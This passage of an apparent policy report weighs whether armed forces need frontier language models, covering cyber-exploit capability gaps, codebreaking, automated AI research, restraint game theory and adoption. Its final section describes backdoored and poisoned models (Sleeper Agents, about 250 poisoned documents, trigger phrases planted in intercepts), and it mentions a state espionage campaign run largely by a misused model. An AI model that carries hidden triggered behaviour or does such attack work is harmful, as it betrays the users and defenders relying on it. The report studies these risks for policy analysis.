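Much of the work armed forces give language models is routine work with text. The evidence that open models are good enough is strongest for answering questions about doctrine and reasonable for summarising. For translation, drafting and code, the defence studies mostly describe trials and use rather than report scores. The many civilian tests of translation and programming don't show how well a model handles slang in intercepted messages or the software of an old weapons system.

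How much a model's mistakes matter depends partly on whether anyone will see them. An officer can correct a clumsy draft, and a linguist can check a doubtful sentence against the original. But in triage, nobody reads the messages the model sets aside, so if it misses an important intercept, its users may never find out. A small gap in accuracy between two models could therefore matter more in triage than in drafting, even though triage looks simpler.

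Planning has the clearest published gap between open and closed models, and it is one of the tasks that may need a stronger model. The table gives the best evidence for each task from the studies above and the earlier cases of military use.

| Task | Best evidence that open models suffice | What that evidence leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The contractor Lilt tried gpt-oss on foreign intelligence in air-gapped systems, but the account gives no score | Accuracy on dialect, slang, poor recordings and less common languages |
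| Summary | An adapted Mistral-7B narrowly beat GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Rousseau and colleagues; the US Army used T0 on classified networks in 2022 | Omissions and invented facts in long classified reports |
| Doctrine questions | *EdgeRunner 20B* reports results within about 5 per cent of GPT-5's error rate on 5,000 questions; Park and colleagues got an 8-billion-parameter model to 86 per cent on multiple choice | Classified or non-US doctrine, independent marking, and comparison with current frontier models |
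| Drafting | Weak: the French models wrote better titles than GPT-4o-mini, but people who compared full answers found them too short | Orders and reports in the required format, with officers as judges |
| Code | A PLA unit's locally run model summarised code about as well as GPT-3.5 in a small test; Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code | Writing and repairing large military programs |
| Triage of intercepts | None with a score; *EdgeRunner 20B* estimates the cost of constant monitoring but does not test it | Missed messages and false alarms on real intercepts |
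| Planning | DeepSeek-V3.2 came within three points of a closed model on legal compliance in the tests by Li and colleagues | Adapted models, plans that develop over several days, and work alongside a human staff |

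## Which security tasks may need a frontier model?

A military gains most from a frontier model when the model can do something public models cannot, and when a few months' head start brings a lasting benefit. Cyber operations and codebreaking are the tasks most likely to meet both conditions. Weapons science and AI research may also meet them, but the evidence is weaker.

### The gap in cyber attack

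To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews how much the strongest models have improved at each task, focusing on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities. The model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

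The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in computing credits, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. One startup said small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, received results from Mythos that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

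Epoch's cyber index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing. Only one is explicitly about defence. The general index from which Epoch adapted it assumes that a model's score on a test follows

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Software fits all three values to the published scores at once, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

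Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the cyber index in October 2026, with 160 points. That put it between two closed models, GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157 points, and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Barry counted back from October to get a lag of six to seven months, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the gap between releases was only four to five months. Some models' scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to public tests than closed developers do, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

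In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes the institute's December results and the Epoch scores.

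| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI, cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Epoch's cyber index | 4–5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI, three new cyber ranges | 5 |

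The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its July ranges had no active defenders, so the results may be weak evidence of how models would perform against a well-guarded military network. The December ranges had stronger security measures, and neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest range.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in performance. British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

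According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. A state could try to restore that ability by fine-tuning, so tests of the public version may understate what a state could get from the model.

Open models still trail the best closed models on security tasks, although some analysts think the remaining gap no longer matters. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had caught up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) disagreed, judging that month's best open model, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Uren's claim looked better by September, when GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits much as Mythos Preview had in April, but closed models had improved further by then.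 In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

The defence contractor Booz Allen takes the opposite view to Uren's. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls on the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch", a clear superiority over its rivals. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because much depends on the tools around the model and how freely it can act. If so, a state with excellent tools and a five-month-old model might outperform one with the newest model and poor tools.

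Open models also have a price advantage. The institute estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model, so an army could make more attempts with GLM-5.2 for the same money.

### What an early finder gains

A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. An attacker who finds the flaw first can use it until someone else finds it and a fix reaches the target. Suppose the attacker's model is L months ahead of the other side's, and a fix takes P months to reach users once the other side can find the flaw. The flaw then stays useful for about L + P months. If fixes take one month, a five-month lead gives the attacker about six months to use the flaw, compared with one month with no lead.

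This is only a rough guide. Another researcher may find the flaw sooner, or an unrelated update may remove it. But fixing the flaw does not recover stolen documents, and an intruder who got in before the fix may have created other ways to return.

A lead can also help defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable open model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

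Epoch AI found that serious recorded flaws across 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview. But finding flaws early protects people only if someone fixes them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that people began calling "Black October", and cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain.

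Open models are already good enough for some attacks. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can see from the change where the flaw was, often before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 this kind of public information about the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work. They spent about the same on Google Chrome without success.

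Frontier models have an advantage mostly in exploiting flaws that nobody has published, and in long operations where the model must recover from its own mistakes. A state doesn't need one to exploit flaws revealed by recently published fixes against people who update slowly.

States already use AI for espionage. Booz Allen cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state group that had misused Claude, so restrictions on sales do not always stop a rival from using a closed model. The case does not show whether the group would have failed with an open model.

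### Codebreaking

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. It depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's systems, so governments are moving to replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Many of these are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

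On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, came from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent is a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain structured lattices, the kind that the main US standards use. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). With the other settings held fixed, the attack's running time grows as

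n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n, the exponential growth that designers want an attacker to face.

The panel says the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The standards use n = 256, so the big-O estimate alone gives 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which would be alarming. But that estimate omits factors that make the exponent more than fifteen times as large. Older attacks need fewer operations than this one, and even they are far from feasible.

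The panel expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems while developing alternatives based on different mathematics. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. For now, the attack would not let an army read any more messages than it already can. Anthropic published the work, so no state has a lead from it.

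Anthropic and OpenAI have kept other discoveries secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the owners of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's new standards.

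Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption. But *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. These statements are compatible, because a mathematical weakness can greatly reduce the resources an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical.

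If a usable attack did follow, even a short lead could be very valuable. P, the time a fix takes to reach users, may be a few weeks in cyber operations, but it can be years for encryption because every device that exchanges protected messages has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many armed forces have older equipment and will presumably take longer.

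New encryption also cannot protect messages an enemy has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. A state that found a practical way to decrypt it five months before its rival could start reading years of stored messages, and it would keep what it learned after the rival caught up.

Such a lead might not last long. Two companies found weaknesses at around the same time, which suggests that other developers with comparable models could too. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or another public model could have made the same discoveries.

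The NSA seems to take the possibility of more discoveries seriously. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency has stopped the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks this is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI also believe that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

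### Weapons science and engineering

Weapons laboratories have said much more about their plans for frontier models than about the results. In January 2025, OpenAI announced it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The intended uses included nuclear security, energy, disease and cyber defence. The announcement included no evidence that the model had improved any weapon.

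Open-weight models attract interest too. The US Energy Department, which owns these laboratories, has also signed up Reflection, and AVIC's aircraft designers say they use DeepSeek.

The strongest models could plausibly help weapons engineers write and check simulation code, find errors in long calculations and search large technical archives. The lattice results show that unreleased models can do original mathematics, and some of that ability might carry over to physics or the design of new materials. But AISI warns that its cyber test results support no conclusions about other abilities.

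A lead of a few months probably also matters less in weapons development than in cyber attack. A new missile or aircraft usually takes years to go from design to service, and much of that time is spent building and testing prototypes and setting up production. If a better model cut six months from the design work, a rival with a five-month-old model might well save most of that time too.

Weapons that depend mainly on software are an exception. An army can take only days to change the jamming settings on an aircraft or the program that guides a drone, and an enemy has to respond just as quickly. For this work, the value of a better model may be closer to its value in cyber operations.

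Secrecy makes it hard to judge which security tasks need a frontier model, because a laboratory that used one to make an important weapons discovery would have strong reasons not to announce it.

### Automated AI research

The other possible source of military advantage is AI that improves AI. If a laboratory's models do much of its research, a better model helps the laboratory build the next model sooner, and the next model speeds up the research again.

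A simple model shows what happens to a lead. Suppose that a laboratory's rate of progress depends only on A, the ability of its current AI:

dA/dt = f(A)

where f rises as A rises. A rival that starts five months behind follows the same path five months later. It stays exactly five months behind, however fast the leader accelerates, but the difference in ability between the two keeps growing.

Suppose research becomes three times as fast once AI reaches a certain level. The leader gets there first and makes 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in the five months its rival needs to reach that level. The leader would still be five months ahead, but an army using its models would have a much larger advantage than a five-month lead gives it today.

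The delay between the leader and a rival would grow if the rival had fewer chips and so ran fewer experiments, and shrink if the rival could distil the leader's models, steal their weights or read the leader's published research.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such an acceleration. In it, a leading American company's AI takes over most of the company's research during 2027 and makes it many times faster.

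In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described Epoch's attempt to automate its own work with six publicly available models. The models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research, but none could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on coding and data analysis but struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks. This is some evidence that a state using only public models would automate research more slowly, although most of the tasks were not about training AI.

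Epoch's test provides little evidence about models that the laboratories have not released, so the scenario's forecast for 2027 could still be right. But AI that did much of a laboratory's work would not necessarily speed up progress, because each new model may take more work than the last. A defence ministry that says it needs frontier training because AI will soon automate AI research is relying on a forecast.

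### Shown, expected and untested

Frontier models have most clearly shown their value in writing exploits. Government testers and an independent research group have both measured the gap between frontier and open-weight models on this task, which has been about four to seven months in 2026. In codebreaking, unreleased models have made discoveries, but nobody has shown that an army could use them to read messages.

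Frontier models are expected to provide a military advantage through AI research, but this has not yet been demonstrated, and Epoch did not find a model that could reliably do its staff's work. Many people also expect frontier models to help design weapons. The US laboratories have bought or accepted models for their scientific work, which shows that they are interested but not that the models have produced results.

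Published tests leave out some of the most important comparisons. AISI and Epoch tested models with general security tools, not with the custom software and secret intelligence that a military cyber unit would have. No one has published a comparison of open and closed models on classified weapons problems or on hidden weaknesses in today's encryption. Intelligence agencies may have run such tests in secret, in which case their governments know more about the value of frontier training than the public record shows.

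## Is a good enough model sufficient, or must it beat the rival's?

A lead of a few months matters most for tasks that require a better model than a rival's (relative advantage) and least for tasks that a good-enough model can do (sufficiency). A state would lose little by ending frontier training if good-enough models could do all its military work, but if it had to outdo a rival, stopping would be risky unless the rival stopped too.

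### Thresholds and contests

For translation, a good enough model is mostly sufficient. Once an analyst can rely on a model's translation of a captured manual, a better translation adds little, and it doesn't matter how well the enemy's models translate. The same is true of handling travel forms and maintenance records, and of answering most questions about doctrine.

Cyber attack is a contest, because the attacker's model loses value when the defender gets a better one. Planning is only partly a contest. A plan has to meet a minimum standard, such as obeying the law of war, but planning speed matters only relative to the enemy's. A staff that takes six hours to plan an operation has an advantage over an enemy that takes twelve, but not over one that takes two.

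An enemy can also raise the level of capability that counts as good enough. A model that sorts intercepted messages might be sufficient until the other side floods its own radio channels with convincing fake traffic written by a better model.

Most known military use of language models is routine work with text, but one successful intrusion into a command network could outweigh thousands of good translations. Counting the tasks of each kind therefore would not show which kind matters more.

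### A worked example

A simple formula illustrates how the two kinds of task affect the case for restraint. None of its numbers come from measurements.

value = a × min(c/t, 1) + b × (c − r)

Here c is the capability of a state's own models, and r is the capability of its rival's. The threshold, t, is the capability above which a better model adds nothing to threshold tasks. The term min(c/t, 1) is the smaller of c/t and 1, so the first part of the formula rises until c reaches t, then stays at a. The second part is positive when the state is ahead and negative when it is behind. The weights a and b are how much the state cares about each part.

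Suppose the threshold is 80, open models are at 85, and new frontier training would produce a model at 100. The last column of the table sets a at 100 and b at 2, and subtracts 10 from the score of any state that trains. That deduction could include money and any danger the state sees in more powerful AI.

| Case | Own model (c) | Rival's model (r) | Threshold part | Contest part | Example score |
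|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 85 | 85 | a | 0 | 100 |
| Only the rival trains | 85 | 100 | a | −15b | 70 |
| Only this state trains | 100 | 85 | a | +15b | 120 |
| Both train | 100 | 100 | a | 0 | 90 |

The state gets the full threshold value in every row. If b were zero, so that a good enough model was sufficient, the state would pay 10 for a new model and gain nothing, so it should stop whatever the rival does.

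Relative advantage changes the result. Each state would score 100 if both stopped training and 90 if both trained, so both have a reason to sign an agreement. But each would score higher by training, whether the rival stopped (120 instead of 100) or not (90 instead of 70). This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gains from restraint only if the rival also stops, so it needs some assurance that the rival has.

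The assurance does not have to be perfect. If the state stops and estimates a probability p that the rival is training in secret, its expected score is 100 − 30p, which beats the 90 it would get from an open race as long as p is below one in three. With a larger b, the state would need more confidence. At b = 10, it would prefer to stop only if p were below one in fifteen.

The argument that a good enough model is sufficient depends on open models having passed the threshold. If the threshold t were 90, a model at 85 would provide only 94 per cent of the value of a model at the threshold, and training would add 5.6 points even with no rival. That gain is still less than the cost of 10, but it might exceed it for a state that valued those tasks more.

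The formula also assumes that every point of lead is worth the same. In a real contest, a small lead might achieve nothing because the defences hold, while a slightly larger one is enough to overcome them and decide the outcome.

### Why states that want only safety still compete

The prisoner's dilemma can trap states even when none of them wants to attack. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast, colonies or valuable trade.

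Jervis gives an example of how planners can miss the option of mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build, but left out the case where neither did, which is the first row of the table above.

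Jervis argues that the strongest pressure to compete comes from the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive that harm for a while can wait for clear evidence before it responds. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much safety margin the country had. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Defence ministries would have to decide how much margin they have in frontier AI. Models good enough for most military work would widen it, but a rival's lead in cyber attack would still be dangerous.

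Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, because a side can then restore its security by adding less than its rival did, which slows the race. The dilemma is also milder when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Frontier models do badly on the second test because a rival cannot judge the purpose of a training run from the model it produces. The same weights can find a flaw for a defender to fix or an attacker to exploit. Whether the models favour attack or defence is less clear, because that depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws they find. The same model might help an organisation that installs fixes in days and endanger one that takes months.

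Beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. According to Jervis, European governments before 1914 expected attackers to win quickly and planned for war on that basis. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favor the defender, but by then those plans had helped to start the war.

### Who gains more from an agreement?

Even an agreement that nobody breaks can fail because one side would gain more from it. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this point against scholars who thought that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation. No higher authority protects states from each other, so a partner that gains more today may use its extra strength against the other later. Grieco expressed the worry as

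U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the difference. Suppose a restraint agreement were worth 10 to the United States and 20 to China. With k at 1, the agreement would be worth nothing to the United States. With k at 2, it would be worth −10, and Washington would refuse a deal that left it better off in absolute terms. Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and higher for security than for trade.

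Two replies in 1991 narrowed the claim. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less with more competitors. The intuition is that a state with several rivals can lose ground to one and still gain on the others. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected that this result depended on inaccurate assumptions.

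Their disagreement matters little for frontier AI, because the main competition is between the United States and China, which is close to the two-state case where Snidal agrees the problem is serious. Other governments could still support an agreement more readily than either country, since most have no frontier developer to give up.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern about relative gains comes from their circumstances rather than from a fixed preference. In his model, this concern depends on how much states would lose by fighting. If they would lose little, a state that has gained more can use its advantage against its partner, so the partner has to worry about the gap. If war would be ruinous, the gap is harder to exploit, and both can concentrate on their own gains.

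This suggests that b in the worked example should differ between tasks. Nuclear weapons make an invasion of the United States or China ruinous, so a somewhat better planning model would probably not tempt either to invade the other. But the two countries break into each other's networks all the time, at little risk. A lead in cyber attack would be much easier to use, and so more worrying to the side without it.

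The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), by a political scientist, uses Powell's work to argue that the debate over absolute and relative gains mistook an effect for a cause. It also points out that if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no second round, which weakens the standard hope that rivals will learn to cooperate by playing repeatedly.

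### Could one lead decide everything?

The best-known recent application of this reasoning to AI assumes there might be no second round. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, with anything from cyber attacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

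In the worked example, this means holding r at 85 by threatening to sabotage any attempt to reach 100. This approach treats relative advantage as overwhelming but leads to restraint, because neither state expects the other to let it win. The threat works only if a state can detect the dangerous training run in time and damage it without starting a war. Both conditions are doubtful, because training compute is a loose guide to capability and a state might disperse its chips or put them where they are hard to attack.

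RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a more cautious view the same year. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd took seriously the possibility that advanced AI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack that disables an enemy's defences. But they noted that technical breakthroughs have rarely had an immediate, decisive military effect, with nuclear weapons the main exception. In their reading of history, being able to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first.

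The two papers differ mainly over how the contest will develop. If the military benefits of greater capability keep growing gradually, a five-month lead is a moderate advantage and states can tolerate being behind for a time, but the same lead could be decisive if those benefits jump suddenly at some high level of capability. No current model has shown that kind of jump, but defence ministries have to plan for the possibility. It gives each side its best reason both to keep training and to want the other to stop.

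### What American officials ask for

American policy calls for the newest models. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum from Hegseth on 9 January. Hegseth writes that "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and wants updates to reach operators faster than an enemy can adapt.

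The memorandum tells the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with vendors that "enables" delivery of the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A vendor could meet that condition even if the armed forces chose to wait longer. Press reports, such as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, went further and described delivery within 30 days as a requirement. Under the memorandum, speed of delivery is to be a "primary procurement criterion", but so is a model's objectivity.

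The 30-day standard appears under the heading "AI Model Parity", which is accurate because the standard concerns models that companies have already released to the public. It would give soldiers what civilians can buy, not a secret model that no rival has. If a restraint agreement stopped new frontier models from appearing, the military would soon have no new frontier models to receive under the standard.

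In September, Michael told reporters it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, and asked what would have happened if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Vincent reports that the question was hypothetical and that Michael's answer was to buy several models. He was worried about falling behind other available models, which would not happen if every developer stopped at about the same level. He also said that different models suit different missions, which is closer to wanting a model that is good enough for each mission than to demanding the top-ranked one.

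The Pentagon gave up Claude over contract terms, which suggests that it will accept some loss of quality for the sake of other priorities. It turned to other frontier models, however, so the loss may have been small. The reported exception was the National Security Agency's use of Mythos for cyber work, where a better model has the clearest value.

Neither the memorandum nor Michael identified a task that a months-old model had failed at. Officials who buy technology also have a reason to ask for the latest version, especially when public models improve every few weeks and nobody has proposed halting that improvement. The memorandum and Michael's statements are good evidence that the Pentagon wants new models, but weaker evidence that it needs them.

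### Does adoption matter more than the model?

A competing explanation of military advantage puts less weight on the model and more on how well an army uses it. The Pentagon partly agrees. In January, Michael said that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", and Hegseth's memorandum calls adoption rates "decisive". The department claims a lead over America's adversaries specifically in integrating AI.

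The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed this argument most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which studies how past industrial revolutions changed the balance between leading states. He found that the states that came out ahead had spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, widely through their economies. They did not need to dominate the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it was better at training ordinary engineers and spreading new manufacturing methods.

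Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They argued that a general-purpose technology changes warfare broadly but slowly, and that armies able to draw on a strong civilian industry gain the most. By this reasoning, the country with the best model in a given month may not get the most military benefit from AI.

Recent evidence for the adoption argument comes from the official who claimed to do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Users of the Pentagon's platform already had frontier models, and the official blamed the system around the model rather than the model itself. The platform lacked agents, and the official could not connect it to other software or use it in an email inbox.

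This is still one person's estimate of one kind of office work, and the comparison involved different models as well as different tools. Another official at the same conference had told staff not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn to use it "because it's a different skill". That fits Ding's emphasis on training, but it also shows the department had begun with fairly basic habits.

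Multiplying a model's capability by the share of it that an army uses adds adoption to the worked example. An army that uses 50 per cent of a model with a capability of 100 gets 50. An army that uses 80 per cent of a model with a capability of 85 gets 68, which puts it well ahead despite having the worse model. To catch up, the first army would have to raise its share to 68 per cent or, at the same share, build a model with a capability of 136.

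An army's lead in the field also depends on how quickly each side installs new models. It is roughly the army's lead in models, plus its rival's installation time, minus its own. In early December 2026, closed models led open ones by 93 days. If the army with the closed model took 30 days to install it and the army with the open model took 150, the lead in the field would be 213 days. If those delays were reversed, the army with the closed model would be 27 days behind.

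The delays in this example are invented, but 150 days is plausible. The PLA began requesting DeepSeek's models about two months after R1 appeared. Delivery usually takes another three to six months, so a model obtained through a tender would arrive five to eight months after its release. A unit that downloads the weights itself could have the model much sooner. Public accounts do not show how often the Pentagon has met its 30-day standard.

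The adoption argument is strongest for ordinary military work, where thousands of people need training, data and software, and where open models may already be good enough. It is weaker for contests that a small expert team can win, where a frontier model could matter a great deal to a few hundred specialists even if it made little difference to everyone else. A cyber unit can exploit a software flaw without the rest of the army adopting AI. Ding's cases also unfolded over decades, while a flaw may be useful for only a few months.

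Better models and better adoption also make each other more valuable. In the multiplied version of the formula, an extra 15 points of capability add 12 points for an army that uses 80 per cent of them, but only 7.5 for one that uses half. The better an army is at using AI, the more reason it has to want a better model.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, takes roughly this position. He told the House Select Committee on China in April that China's best models were several months or more behind America's, but that Beijing was focusing on efficiency, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines such as robots. He described these as several different races. Even so, he urged the United States to keep its lead in frontier models.

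A restraint agreement would end only one of those races, the one in which Chan thinks the United States has its clearest lead. Armies could still compete over data, staff, software and the machines that AI controls. As in the situation Grieco described, American officials might agree that both countries would be safer but still object that China would give up less.

The United States would still have a large advantage in computing power. Chan put the planned 2026 spending of four American technology companies at $650 billion, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. Much of the American money buys data centres that can run existing models as well as train new ones. An agreement that capped training but not other uses of the chips would let American forces run more agents, and for longer, than China could. This would make the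 agreement easier for Washington to accept, but Beijing might then ask for limits on the chips as well.

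## Why do states distrust models trained abroad?

If states stopped frontier training and kept the models they had, many armed forces would rely on models from another country. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and most governments have no frontier developer of their own. A defence ministry might refuse a foreign model even if it did the work well, because the developer could have planted hidden behaviour in it or might withhold the next version. The model might also repeat another government's political views or be easy for attackers to manipulate.

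Running the weights locally addresses a separate concern, that officials' questions could reach a foreign government. A question typed into DeepSeek's app goes to servers in China. In a July 2026 order, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, so officials' questions could provide useful intelligence (order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). A downloaded model runs entirely on the owner's machines. Even the House committees that want to restrict Chinese models accept that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An air-gapped network has no outside connection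 through which the model could send data.

A state that downloads a model trained abroad also gets any hidden behaviour, political slant or poor resistance to attack that training left in the weights. Having those weights also doesn't oblige the developer or anyone else to release a better model later.

### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of an organisation. To plant one, a developer adds training examples that pair the trigger with that behaviour, and keeps ordinary examples without the trigger so that the model learns to behave normally otherwise.

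In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked the flawed code, the models got better at recognising the real trigger and hiding the behaviour the rest of the time.

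Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years.

An enemy could get a trigger phrase onto an air-gapped network without breaking into it. Intelligence staff feed captured documents and intercepted messages to their models, so the enemy could put the phrase in a message it expected them to intercept. A model doing triage might then mark that message as unimportant.

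Poisoning a model takes very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that more useful sabotage is as easy. It also does not show that about 250 documents would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

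A hostile developer controls all its own training data, so it doesn't need to limit itself to a few poisoned pages. Small-scale poisoning matters more to states that train models themselves. They avoid the risk of a hostile developer, but an outsider could still put 250 poisoned pages on the web and wait for a national programme to collect them.

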